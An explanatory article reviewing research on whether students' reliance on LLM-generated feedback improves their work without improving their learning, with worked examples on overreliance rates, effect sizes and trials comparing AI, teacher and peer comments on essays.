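# Cognitive offloading and overreliance on AI-generated feedback in students, and whether AI literacy instruction reduces them

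## What are cognitive offloading, overreliance and AI literacy?

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. People do it with shopping lists and calculators, and students now do it with generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request. The generative AI students use in schools and universities is nearly always a large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT. An LLM can write an essay or solve a problem for a student. It can also give feedback on a student's own attempt within seconds and as often as the student likes, which few teachers can do. Teachers and researchers worry that students will depend too much on this help, a problem they call overreliance. Many schools hope to prevent it by teaching AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and skill to use AI well.

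Suppose a student writes a history essay, pastes the draft into a chatbot and asks for comments. The chatbot replies that the second paragraph asserts a cause without evidence, and that the conclusion only repeats the introduction. The student makes the changes, and the essay earns 70 instead of the 62 the draft would have earned. The higher mark shows that the essay improved, but not whether the student became better at writing essays.

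A mark of 70 on an essay revised with a chatbot doesn't show whether the student learned anything from the feedback. The student may have understood why a paragraph needed evidence and will supply some unprompted next time, or may have pasted in whatever the chatbot proposed and been unable to explain the changes an hour later. To tell the difference, a researcher has to measure unaided performance, meaning what the student can do without AI. A stricter test sets an essay on a different topic to measure transfer, the use of something learned on one task in a new one. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA school tests, similarly concluded that higher short-term performance does not automatically indicate durable learning, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*.

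Studies report results in marks, rubric points or shares of correct answers, which makes them hard to compare. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, and call the result an effect size, often written d. If one group averages 70 and another 65 on a test with an SD of 10, then d = (70 − 65) / 10 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the higher group would score higher than about 69% of the lower group. By a common rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

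### When offloading costs something

The usual definition of cognitive offloading comes from psychology. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define it as the use of physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, which reduces the mental demand. Their examples are tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The definition does not imply that offloading is bad.

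Typing a request into a chatbot fits the definition of cognitive offloading, but stretches it somewhat. A phone reminder stores a fact its owner already knew, whereas an LLM can supply reasoning the user never did. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, use the term in this wider sense, for students who delegate key reasoning steps to the model. They warn that this can reduce effortful processing and weaken opportunities to develop critical thinking.

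Whether cognitive offloading matters depends on what the task is for. A shopper with a list needs the groceries, not the ability to recite the list, and an office worker may just need a clear memo by noon. A school essay is different because the teacher sets it to give the student practice in finding evidence and ordering an argument, and hardly anyone needs the essay itself. A student who has an AI do those things misses the practice. The student loses practice only in the parts they hand over, though, and most history teachers could accept a student using software to format footnotes.

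*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) describes three experiments on the trade-off between immediate performance and memory, each with 172 people who copied patterns. In the first, when the researchers made offloading harder, people did it less. They performed worse on the copying task but remembered the patterns more accurately in an unexpected test. In the second, people knew that the test was coming, and offloading still hurt their memory. In the third, the researchers forced some people to offload as much as possible, but those who knew about the test could almost completely counteract the harm to their memory. A person's goal while offloading therefore seems to affect how much they remember, at least under some conditions.

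Copying patterns is very different from revising an essay, so these results only suggest what to look for in students. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), a review of research on remembering past information, reports that people who unexpectedly lose access to their notes do worse than people who relied on memory all along. This finding also only suggests what to look for, but a student who has revised every essay with a chatbot and then sits an exam without one is in a somewhat similar position.

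### Comments, answers and the cases in between

AI-generated feedback consists of comments, hints or corrections on work a student has already attempted. Answer-giving AI supplies the solution or the text itself, before or instead of the student's attempt. The same chatbot does both, often in consecutive prompts, but only feedback requires the student to write a draft first, so an experiment in which students lose skill after copying AI answers can't show that AI comments have the same effect.

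Plenty of cases fall between the two. A hint, such as a question about what happened to bread prices before the French Revolution, leaves most of the work to the student, although enough hints can lead any student to the answer. A worked correction in algebra identifies the line with the wrong sign and shows the right step, so the student sees the error but doesn't fix it. A rewritten sentence is feedback because it responds to the student's own attempt, but it leaves the student nothing to work out. A useful way to compare these cases is by how much of the correction they leave to the student.

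Surveys of AI use often blur these cases, especially in their most quoted figures. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, though only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into it. The other options included explaining concepts, summarising articles and structuring thoughts, but none covered feedback on a draft, so the 94% doesn't measure feedback use. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) summarises a US survey from late 2025 in which 46% of secondary students reported using AI for "editing my writing", which could mean anything from a comment about a comma to a new paragraph.

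*Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in spring 2026, found that seven in ten used AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 40% got feedback after first writing their own answer, or about 28% of all teens, and 43% checked whether a finished answer was correct. But 63% of users also got answers from AI in some form, and 77% got help without direct answers. Those two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of users did both.

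The best figure for university students is older. Open Forum's *How students use – and abuse – AI* (2025) reports that 49% of 6,960 students surveyed at four Australian universities between August and October 2024 used AI for feedback. The survey defined feedback broadly, including suggested text edits and additional ideas. Of the students who did not use AI this way, 28% hadn't known that they could. In *GenAI vs teachers*, Buckingham Shum and Girdler (2025) relay the caution that very few of the students surveyed would yet have had AI feedback grounded in their own course materials, which universities have since begun to offer.

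### What the student does with a comment

Uptake is the extent to which a student reads, judges and acts on feedback. A comment on a draft is worth little if the student never acts on it. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, distinguish between providing comments and using them. Generative AI has made comments fast and cheap to provide, but students may still misunderstand them, dismiss them because they distrust the source, or accept them without thinking.

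Feedback literacy is the ability to understand feedback, judge it and act on it. Alsaiari and colleagues also include managing one's feelings about criticism, and they treat feedback literacy as something students develop through practice rather than a fixed trait. It overlaps with self-regulated learning, which means planning, monitoring, evaluating and adjusting one's own learning. The history student who rereads the draft and notices the missing evidence before opening the chatbot is regulating their own learning. A student who submits every draft to the AI without rereading it has offloaded the work of noticing problems, even if they write every word of the revision themselves. This kind of offloading is the most specific to feedback, and it can't be detected by checking who wrote each sentence.

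### Two problems called overreliance

Researchers use "overreliance" to mean either accepting incorrect AI output or depending on AI for work one should be learning to do. Puppart and Aru (2025) address both in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They discuss the fear that constant access to ready-made answers will discourage students from developing their own abilities, and they measure how often students adopt a wrong recommendation.

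Accepting wrong feedback and depending on the chatbot can occur separately. If every comment the chatbot makes is correct, a student who accepts them all never accepts an error, but may still be unable to revise an essay alone. A strong writer might let the chatbot change a correct date to a wrong one without becoming a worse writer. More accurate models will make wrong acceptances rarer, but they won't necessarily reduce dependence and might increase it, since a student whose chatbot is nearly always right has less reason to check. Lessons about AI's mistakes are meant to reduce wrong acceptances, and it's not obvious why they should do much about dependence.

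Under-reliance, the opposite of overreliance, is the error of rejecting correct AI output. Any attempt to make students warier of AI risks increasing under-reliance.

### Eight suggestions, four of them wrong

The numbers in this example are invented. The layout follows Puppart and Aru, who showed Estonian high school seniors eight ChatGPT recommendations, four right and four wrong. (Theirs were answers to maths puzzles. These are comments on an essay.)

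Suppose a student sees four right suggestions and four wrong ones, and accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions accepted, 2/4 or 50%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions rejected, 1/4 or 25%. Discrimination is the share of right suggestions accepted minus the share of wrong suggestions accepted, here 75% − 50% = 25 percentage points.

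Now the student takes a lesson on the failings of AI and sees eight fresh suggestions. The table gives two ways that might go.

| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Overreliance | Under-reliance | Discrimination | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 5 of 8 |
| After, if only warier | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 5 of 8 |
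| After, if a better judge | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 25% | 50 points | 6 of 8 |

The lesson halves overreliance in both outcomes, so both would look like successes in a study that measured only overreliance. But the warier student now rejects more suggestions, good and bad alike, and makes exactly as many good decisions as before. A student who rejects every suggestion has an overreliance rate of zero but shows no ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

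Some studies use a more technical version of the same idea from signal detection theory. Clerc and colleagues use it to measure how selectively students accept well-specified prompts over vague ones. One index, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well students tell good from bad, and a separate index measures their general readiness to say yes. The formula is d′ = z(share of right accepted) − z(share of wrong accepted), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 75% becomes 0.67, 50% becomes 0 and 25% becomes −0.67. Before the lesson, the student accepts 75% of the right and 50% of the wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.67. If the student only becomes warier, the shares fall to 50% and 25%, and d′ is still 0.67. If the student becomes a better judge, only the share of wrong accepted falls, to 25%, and d′ doubles to 1.34.

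Testing students on equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions makes suspicion look more useful than it is when the AI is mostly right. Suppose the AI makes 40 suggestions, 36 of them right, and the acceptance rates in the table stay the same. Before the lesson, the student accepts 27 right suggestions and rejects 2 wrong ones, making 29 good decisions. The warier student accepts only 18 right suggestions and rejects 3 wrong ones, making 21 good decisions, 8 fewer than before. This count treats missing an improvement and adopting an error as equally bad, but adopting an error might be worse, as when a nursing student is calculating a dose. Measuring these rates well also takes many students, because with only four suggestions of each kind, one changed decision moves a student's rate by 25 percentage points.

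### What AI literacy includes

AI literacy means knowing how AI works and fails, and being able to use and evaluate it well. Clerc and colleagues describe the usual conception as a set of competencies that also includes evaluating the social and ethical implications of AI, and they stress that factual knowledge is not enough for working with an LLM. A student may be able to explain that an LLM produces text by predicting the next word and still accept a wrong comment about the causes of the French Revolution. Spotting the wrong comment also doesn't teach the student to write a better paragraph. A quiz on how LLMs work, a discrimination score and an essay written without AI measure different things, so a lesson could improve any one of them without improving the others.

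It is unclear how many students get such lessons. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of teens said a teacher had discussed in class when they should and should not use AI for schoolwork. Only 26% said a teacher had discussed how to tell whether information from AI is accurate or trustworthy, the topic closest to discrimination. Yet in a winter 2025–26 survey that Langreo and Baker cite, nearly eight in ten educators said high school students in their district were receiving lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. Both could be true, since many students may not attend or remember the lessons their district offers.

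## Why might feedback improve a piece of work without teaching the student?

A student can fix an essay without understanding what was wrong with it. Psychologists and education researchers studied this problem in classrooms, in laboratories and with tutoring software for decades before ChatGPT. They proposed several overlapping explanations, some of which have weaker evidence than their fame suggests.

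### Comments need a student who works on them

Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, drew on 12 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Feedback raised achievement by 0.79 SD on average, about twice the 0.40 they treat as typical of influences on schooling. The effect varied widely by type of feedback, averaging 1.10 for cues about how to do a task and 0.14 for praise.

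Hattie and Timperley describe the purpose of feedback as closing the gap between a student's current understanding or performance and a goal. A student who pastes in a chatbot's sentence brings the draft closer to the goal without improving their own understanding.

Feedback may improve a piece of work without teaching the student when it applies only to that piece. "Your second paragraph needs evidence" helps with one essay, whereas a comment about the process of writing, such as "Check that every claim about causes has a source behind it", can be used again next month. Hattie and Timperley conclude that comments about a task often fail to carry over to other tasks. They cite a 1998 study by Thompson, in which students improved on the questions they had received feedback on but did not apply it to others. They also describe an experiment with LOGO, a programming language in which students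 steer an on-screen "turtle". Students who received very specific feedback on each attempt didn't learn to judge how far to turn it, and they used better strategies once the researchers reduced the feedback. If AI comments work the same way, line-by-line corrections should improve the current draft a lot and the next essay only a little.

*The power of internal feedback* (Nicol, 2021) describes how students generate internal feedback by comparing what they know with a reference, such as a teacher's comment, a source they have read or a memory of earlier work. In advice to lecturers, Nicol (2021) adds that students learn from a comment only if they compare it with their own work and build new understanding from the comparison. Hattie and Timperley report that effective learners generate their own feedback as they work, while less effective learners depend much more on the teacher or the task.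 A chatbot that comments on every draft gives students less reason to look for faults themselves, and students who rarely looked before may lose the most.

Feedback can also make performance worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 SD on average, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons, and sampling error could not explain this. These results are a good reason to test feedback before trusting it, but they are weaker evidence about learning, because the comparisons measured performance and many of the studies took place outside classrooms.

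*Feedback Interventions*, a shorter 1998 article by Kluger and DeNisi, offers an explanation based on attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gaps they notice, but they can attend to only a few at once. Praise or harsh criticism draws attention to the self, which leaves less for the task. In figures that Hattie and Timperley reproduce from the 1996 analysis, feedback had an effect size of 0.09 with praise and 0.34 without it. The effect size was 0.08 when feedback strongly threatened self-esteem and 0.47 when the threat was small.

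These figures suggest both a drawback and an advantage of AI feedback. A chatbot that opens each reply with a compliment may waste some of the student's attention, but a private comment from software probably threatens a nervous student less than the same comment from a teacher. Kluger and DeNisi also found that feedback helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, which for most students include essay writing, so the people who need feedback most tend to benefit least from it.

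### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter published the guidance hypothesis, a theory about how people learn movements. Under this theory, feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice by guiding the learner towards the right movement, but the learner may come to rely on it and perform worse once it stops. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite write in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that feedback helps learners who use it to reduce error but harms those who rely on it.

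Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, tested the idea for the US Army, which trains soldiers to shoot with good feedback and then sends them to places where dust, smoke and poor light limit it. They used the word "overreliance" and proposed that people who are always told how they did may never learn to detect their own errors. This becomes a problem only when the feedback is removed, because during practice they can rely on it to find their errors.

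In one of their experiments, 48 students at the University of California, Los Angeles practised moving a slide along a track, with two changes of direction, in exactly 550 milliseconds. Students in two of the groups made 102 attempts each. One group was told its time after every attempt, and the other after every third. A third group made only 34 attempts, with feedback on all of them, to separate the effect of the amount of feedback from that of the amount of practice. During practice, the group with feedback on every third attempt made somewhat larger errors and improved more slowly, as the hypothesis predicts. Two days later, when no one received feedback, that group did slightly better, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

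Schmidt and Shapiro based their conclusion on six experiments taken together and on earlier studies with clearer results. Some of those earlier studies had a serious flaw. Researchers gave every group ten pieces of feedback, so people who received it after every tenth attempt made 100 attempts, while people who received it after every attempt made 10. The first group may have remembered the movement better simply because it practised more.

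Later reviews give the guidance hypothesis little support. *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) analysed 40 studies and found the predicted reversal only under narrow conditions, including particular laboratory tasks and extensive practice. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reducing feedback, either during practice or on later tests. McKay and colleagues also judged the studies far too small to detect an effect reliably, so the hypothesis could still be right.

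Individual experiments also have conflicting results. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning a new arm movement retained it better when they heard feedback on every attempt than on only half. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, which tested balance with feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of attempts, only the 67% group improved.

The guidance hypothesis is useful for making predictions about AI feedback but is poor evidence for them. It predicts that students who get comments on every draft will revise well, then struggle to find faults when they work alone. AI feedback also differs from the feedback used in studies of movement. A time in milliseconds shows learners the size of their error but leaves them to work out the correction, whereas a chatbot's comment usually includes a reason and often a correction. The reason might teach the student more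 than a number could, but the correction might leave the student with less to do.

### Performance, learning and desirable difficulties

Pan and Bjork (2020) define learning as a relatively permanent change that supports transfer and retention over weeks, months and years. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice. In *Learning versus performance*, a review of research on this distinction, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) call performance an often unreliable index of learning.

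Bjork (2009) traces this idea to learning theorists of the 1940s and 1950s. In a later version, he and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish the storage strength of a memory, roughly how well a person has learned something, from its retrieval strength, how easily it comes to mind now. A student who has just read a chatbot's comment about adding evidence can easily remember to add some, but may have forgotten the comment by an exam months later. A test given the same afternoon could therefore make the feedback seem to have taught the student much more than it did.

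Robert Bjork's term "desirable difficulties" refers to conditions that make practice harder and slower but help people remember more later. Standard examples include spacing study sessions and trying to recall an answer before looking it up. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies this research to AI tutoring and summarises the principle as making learning effortful, even if initial performance suffers. For a student revising an essay, searching for the weak paragraph could be a desirable difficulty, and a chatbot that identifies the paragraph removes it.

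Difficulty does not always help students learn. A student who has never learned what counts as historical evidence could reread a draft many times without finding its problems. Hattie and Timperley argue that feedback works best on faulty interpretations, and that a student who lacks the basic knowledge needs further teaching instead. The theory of desirable difficulties therefore predicts that self-diagnosis will benefit only students who know enough to have a chance of succeeding. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that researchers studying generative AI have given too little attention to the gap between performance and learning.

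### The assistance dilemma

Designers of tutoring software had to decide how much help to give long before LLMs existed. Too little help leaves students stuck, and too much does the exercise for them. Koedinger and Aleven named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. Many programs offered increasingly specific hints, ending with the answer.

Even when software offers carefully graded hints, students can click through them quickly just to reach the answer. Ryan Baker and colleagues observed this in the early 2000s among school students using mathematics software, and described it as a form of "gaming the system". Students who gamed the system often learned less than their classmates. The gaming may not have caused the poor learning, because a student who is already lost has good reason to want the answer.

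A chatbot usually has no fixed sequence of hints. In under a minute, a student can ask what is wrong with a paragraph, ask how to fix it, and then request the fixed version. The assistance dilemma predicts that the benefit of AI feedback depends on when it arrives and how much of the solution it reveals, and that students under time pressure will tend to ask for more help than is good for their learning.

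### Feeling that one has understood

Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) reviewed evidence that people often misunderstand how they learn and remember, which leads them to misjudge their progress and study badly. Bjork and Yan (2014) explain that a student who wrongly believes they know something stops studying it too early. One of their examples is watching someone else carry out a procedure, which can look easy until the student has to do it.

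Reading a well-written correction is like watching someone else do the work. The student sees the problem and the solution together, finds both obvious, and may conclude that they could have solved it themselves. AI comments are especially likely to cause this because, as Alsaiari and colleagues note, they can be fluent and plausible even when they are imprecise or wrong. However, the research on faulty self-judgement predates LLMs, so applying it to AI comments is an extrapolation. If it holds, students who receive AI feedback will overestimate how well they can do the next task alone. Some researchers also suspect an effect they call metacognitive laziness, where students stop checking their own understanding because the AI seems to be doing it for them.

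For the same reason, student satisfaction is weak evidence of learning. Hattie and Timperley observe that people like getting feedback even when it has no effect on their performance. Kluger and DeNisi criticise an influential 1956 review for treating people's wish to hear feedback as evidence that feedback improved their performance.

### What generative AI changes

None of these explanations depends on AI. A teacher who rewrites a student's paragraphs creates the same problem, but a teacher with 30 essays rarely has time to rewrite them all. Hattie and Timperley describe three drawbacks of seeking feedback: the effort of getting it, the embarrassment of asking, and the risk of misinterpreting it. A chatbot nearly eliminates the effort and much of the embarrassment, so a student can show it six drafts in an afternoon, more than they would show a teacher. The risk of misinterpretation remains,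 and may grow with the number of comments.

Easy access to feedback also changes when students seek it. A student who waits a week for a teacher's comments has time to reread the draft, whereas a student with a chatbot can ask as soon as a sentence feels awkward. In *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, which reports a trial of direct, reflective and hybrid AI feedback, Ates (2026) argues that giving students AI critique before they diagnose problems themselves shifts much of the work of evaluation to the system.

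### An illustration: two students with the same mark

In an invented example, Maya and Tom each write a history essay worth 60 marks. Each draft has five faults, such as a claim without evidence, and fixing each one adds 2 marks.

Maya and Tom write drafts with the same five faults. Maya rereads hers and finds three of them before asking a chatbot for feedback, while Tom asks straight away. The chatbot lists all five faults for each student. Both students fix them and get 70, so the revised essays don't show which student had found three of the faults alone.

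Maya compared her list with the chatbot's and learned which two kinds of fault she tends to miss. Tom learned what was wrong with his essay, but nothing about how well he can check one himself.

A month later, both write an essay on a new topic without AI. Both still tend to make the same mistakes, so each first draft again has five faults and would score 60. Maya finds and fixes four of hers, and Tom finds and fixes one of his.

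| | Essay 1, draft | Faults found before using AI | Essay 1, revised with AI | Faults found in essay 2, no AI | Essay 2, final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60 | 3 of 5 | 70 | 4 of 5 | 68 |
| Tom | 60 | Did not look | 70 | 1 of 5 | 62 |

Maya scored 6 marks more than Tom on the unaided essay, a difference that didn't show in their revised essays. If Tom had read the five comments closely and remembered them, he might also have found four faults and scored 68, and Maya's extra work would have gained her nothing. Two students are too few to show that the extra work caused the difference, since Maya may already have been the better editor. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning many students to diagnose first or to go straight to the AI, then comparing the two groups' average unaided marks.

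### The case for letting the AI do some of the work

The strongest reason to expect learning from AI feedback is that people can think about only a few things at once. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from this limit. A student struggling with commas, citation format and the causes of the French Revolution at the same time may do badly at all three. If software handles the commas, the student loses some practice in punctuation but has more attention for the causes, and so may get more practice in historical reasoning.

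This argument depends on whether the student uses the freed attention to think harder about the French Revolution or to finish early. One of the copying experiments described earlier gives some support to the first possibility, because offloading hardly reduced what people remembered when they knew about the memory test.

A good comment can also show a student how an expert reads. A student who doesn't know that historians look for evidence behind causal claims is unlikely to discover it by rereading their own draft. Sweller's research on worked examples supports this, since beginners in subjects such as algebra often learn more from studying solutions than from attempting the same problems unaided. A chatbot's comment on a student's paragraph could work like a small worked example if the student studies it.

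Older research on feedback includes many cases where comments, or even answers, helped students. Hattie and Timperley describe experiments by Ruth Butler in which students who received only comments made learning gains, while students who received only marks, or marks with comments, did not. In a 1985 study by Kulhavy and colleagues, students answered multiple-choice questions about a passage and received feedback of varying length. Students who were told only the correct answer did better later than students who received a long explanation of why the other answers were wrong. This suggests that giving answers doesn't always harm learning, and that a chatbot's long explanations may help less than a short correction.

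### Where the two views disagree

Under both views, AI feedback can raise the mark on a revised draft, so a higher mark doesn't show which view is right. The views differ on what should happen afterwards.

| What a researcher could measure | If AI feedback replaces practice | If AI feedback frees attention and models good judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A new essay written weeks later without AI | Students who had AI feedback do no better than students who revised alone, and perhaps worse | Students who had AI feedback do better |
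| Finding faults in an unfamiliar essay without AI | AI feedback weakens this skill most | AI feedback improves it, because students have seen what an expert looks for |
| More detailed comments | Better revised drafts, worse unaided work | Better revised drafts and better unaided work, until the detail overwhelms the student |
| Diagnosing one's own draft before seeing the AI's comments | A clear gain in later unaided work | Little gain, and possibly a loss for beginners |
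| Letting AI handle only spelling and formatting | Weaker spelling and formatting, with no gain in reasoning | Better reasoning, even on later work without AI |

AI feedback may help some students learn while hindering others. A beginner who can't yet recognise an unsupported claim could learn from being shown several, while a student who can already spot them might lose the habit of looking. An experiment that reports only the class average could find almost no effect, even if the feedback helped half the students and set the other half back.

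## Does AI feedback improve the work students hand in?

Students seem to revise somewhat better with AI comments than with none, but little evidence suggests that they revise better than with a teacher's comments. The clearest gain over human feedback comes from a trial in which teaching assistants checked the AI's suggestions before students saw them. Most of this evidence concerns second drafts of the same work.

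### Compared with no feedback

*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first randomised experiments on LLM feedback. In it, 459 upper secondary students learning English as a foreign language wrote an argumentative essay and then revised it. One group revised with comments from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from the first year of ChatGPT. The other group got only a general instruction to revise (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*).

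The AI comments improved the revised essays by 0.19 standard deviations, so the average student with feedback would outscore about 58% of students without it. The effect is small by Cohen's rule of thumb, though the model that wrote the comments is now very old. An automated scoring program, trained on essays marked by experts, graded the revisions. There is no reason to think its scores favoured either group, but they may not reflect improvements that a teacher would notice.

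The comments raised students' task motivation by 0.36 SD and positive emotions by 0.34 SD, both more than they improved the essays. Students also rated the comments 1.19 SD more useful than the other group rated its instruction to revise, a difference about six times the improvement in the essays. Almost any comments would seem more useful than a bare instruction to revise, but the gap is another reason not to judge feedback by how much students like it.

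The effect on essays may be small partly because many students ignore comments. *Feedback from generative AI* used data from an educational technology company to analyse 655 writing tasks that teachers had set for 14,236 students in grades 1 to 12. Around half of the students changed nothing in their text after receiving AI feedback. If half a class never revises and so gains nothing, an average effect of 0.19 means that the other half gained 0.38. Meyer and colleagues asked their students to revise, so fewer students probably ignored the comments. The benefit in an ordinary classroom could therefore be smaller than in their experiment.

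Results from programming courses are also modest. Chen and colleagues describe a trial by Zhou and colleagues (2025) with 257 beginners, about half of whom got GPT-4 comments on their errors in addition to the standard error messages. While the comments were available, those students were less likely to get stuck, and their final submissions scored slightly higher. *It's Complicated* (2026) reports less consistent results from a live programming course. Students who received AI feedback solved exercises faster in one period of the course, but those who received its more diagnostic form in another period solved them more slowly. Feedback was not clearly associated with whether students eventually solved an exercise.

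### Compared with teachers and classmates

Most students already get at least some comments from a teacher, so few schools are choosing between AI feedback and none. In *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 90 bachelor's students at the University of Zurich to receive comments from teachers, classmates or AI on an essay about a fictitious school evaluation. The AI was a customised version of GPT-4 with access to the lecture slides, readings and marking criteria. Teachers had about 30 minutes per essay.

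The researchers designed the study to compare only the comments. Every student first reviewed a classmate's essay, because giving feedback can also teach a student something. The comments all followed the same template and did not reveal who or what had written them. Everyone waited seven days for feedback, which made the comparison fairer but removed the AI's speed, one of its main attractions.

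Essays improved whether students received comments from a teacher, a classmate or an AI, but they improved least with the AI's comments. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, students with teacher comments averaged 3.04 out of 4 for argumentation, against 2.59 for students with AI comments. On formal quality, which covered citations, typing errors and length, the averages were 4.64 out of 6 with teacher comments, 4.65 with a classmate's and 4.17 with the AI's. The AI group's lower score here is surprising, since software seems well suited to checking citations. The three groups did not differ significantly in content quality, but with about 30 students in each, the study could reliably detect only medium to large differences.

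Students didn't recognize that the teacher comments were the most helpful. They rated the teacher comments 6.7 out of 10 for fairness, compared with 8.5 for the AI comments, and found all three sources about equally useful. Teacher comments improved argumentation most among students who already had a good attitude to feedback, such as believing that they help make it valuable. Feedback literacy may therefore matter more when comments are demanding.

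Better feedback doesn't guarantee better revisions. In *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, Farrokhnia, Latifi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 graduate students to receive feedback on an argumentative essay from a teacher, from AI given a simple prompt, or from AI prompted to reason step by step. The step-by-step prompt produced the best feedback, according to a rubric for argumentation, but the students who received it did not improve their essays significantly more than those with teacher feedback, or significantly less, despite the paper's title. With about 23 students per group, a simple comparison of averages has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so the study can't show that the kinds of feedback worked equally well.

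Chen and colleagues compared comments by OpenAI's o1 model with those of nine teaching assistants on 90 short answers about computer code. The model's comments scored higher on average than the assistants', although one assistant often wrote the best comment. They did not test whether the better comments led to better answers.

Teacher feedback may still help more than AI feedback on harder work. *Feedback Without the Wait* (2026) describes a study by Pecuchova and colleagues of 262 engineering students who received AI feedback, teacher feedback or none. Students often considered the AI feedback comparable to a teacher's, but teacher feedback produced larger gains on complex modelling tasks. This matches the Zurich result, where teachers had their largest advantage over AI in argumentation.

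### When teaching assistants edit the AI's suggestions

FeedbackWriter is a program that suggests comments on student essays to teaching assistants. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested it with 354 students and 11 assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For each item in the marking criteria, GPT-4o found the relevant sentences in an essay, judged whether they met the criterion and drafted a comment. For example, if a student had discussed the market for oat milk but left out almond milk, the draft comment was a question about how consumers choose between the two. The assistants could insert, edit or ignore each comment, and the program sent nothing to students without an assistant's approval.

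The course had two essay assignments. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the assistants, along with their classes, to use the AI suggestions on either the first or the second, so students generally received feedback both with and without AI. On the assignment without AI, assistants still had the same criteria and a stock of comments from earlier semesters, which makes this a much stronger comparison than an instruction to revise.

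Average scores rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final draft with AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for first drafts and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate the advantage of AI suggestions at 5 percentage points, or about two more criteria met, with an effect size of 0.50.

The assistants reversed 11% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met a criterion, and they edited 806 of the AI or stock comments after inserting them. Just over half of all their comments began as AI suggestions. Several assistants said the AI was stricter than they were, and they preferred this because they found it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to find a mistake the AI had missed.

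Students may have revised better because they got more feedback. On first drafts of the first assignment, assistants gave an average of 10.5 comments with AI suggestions and 6.6 without. On the second assignment, the averages were 15.1 and 7.5. Assistants took about as long with the AI as without it, so it didn't save staff time.

A weakness of the trial is that GPT-4o graded the essays using the same procedure that had produced its suggestions. Lu and colleagues argue that this did little harm, because students wrote the essays themselves and the suggestions didn't contain the answers. They also had an expert mark 60 of the essays, and GPT-4o's judgements matched the expert's about 85% of the time. But when GPT-4o wrongly flags something as missing from an essay, it can suggest a change and later award marks for it. The assistants would have caught some of these errors, though probably not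 all. Having experts mark both groups' essays without knowing which group each came from would remove the problem.

Other teachers may check AI suggestions less carefully than the Michigan assistants, who had trained for a semester in giving feedback. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) found that 117 teachers reviewed 1,349 AI comments and left about 80% unchanged. Many of those comments may have needed no changes, but the teachers may also have approved some without checking them carefully.

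### Why the comparison group changes the effect

The effect of AI feedback depends heavily on what the comparison group received. Suppose students who revise their essays with AI comments average 70, and marks have a standard deviation of 10. The table compares that average with four invented alternatives.

| Compared with | Average mark | Apparent effect of AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The same students' first drafts | 62 | 0.8 |
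| Students who revise with no feedback | 66 | 0.4 |
| Students told only which parts are wrong | 68 | 0.2 |
| Students who revise with a teacher's comments | 72 | −0.2 |

A study could therefore report a large benefit, a small one or a slight harm from the same comments. Comparing revised essays with first drafts makes feedback look most effective, because students can improve an essay just by rereading it. Weidlich and colleagues had no group without feedback, so the improvement in all three of their groups doesn't show how much any of the comments helped. Farrokhnia and colleagues also gave every student some form of feedback, as did Lu and colleagues. Of these four trials of essay feedback, only the one by Meyer and colleagues compared AI comments with no comments.

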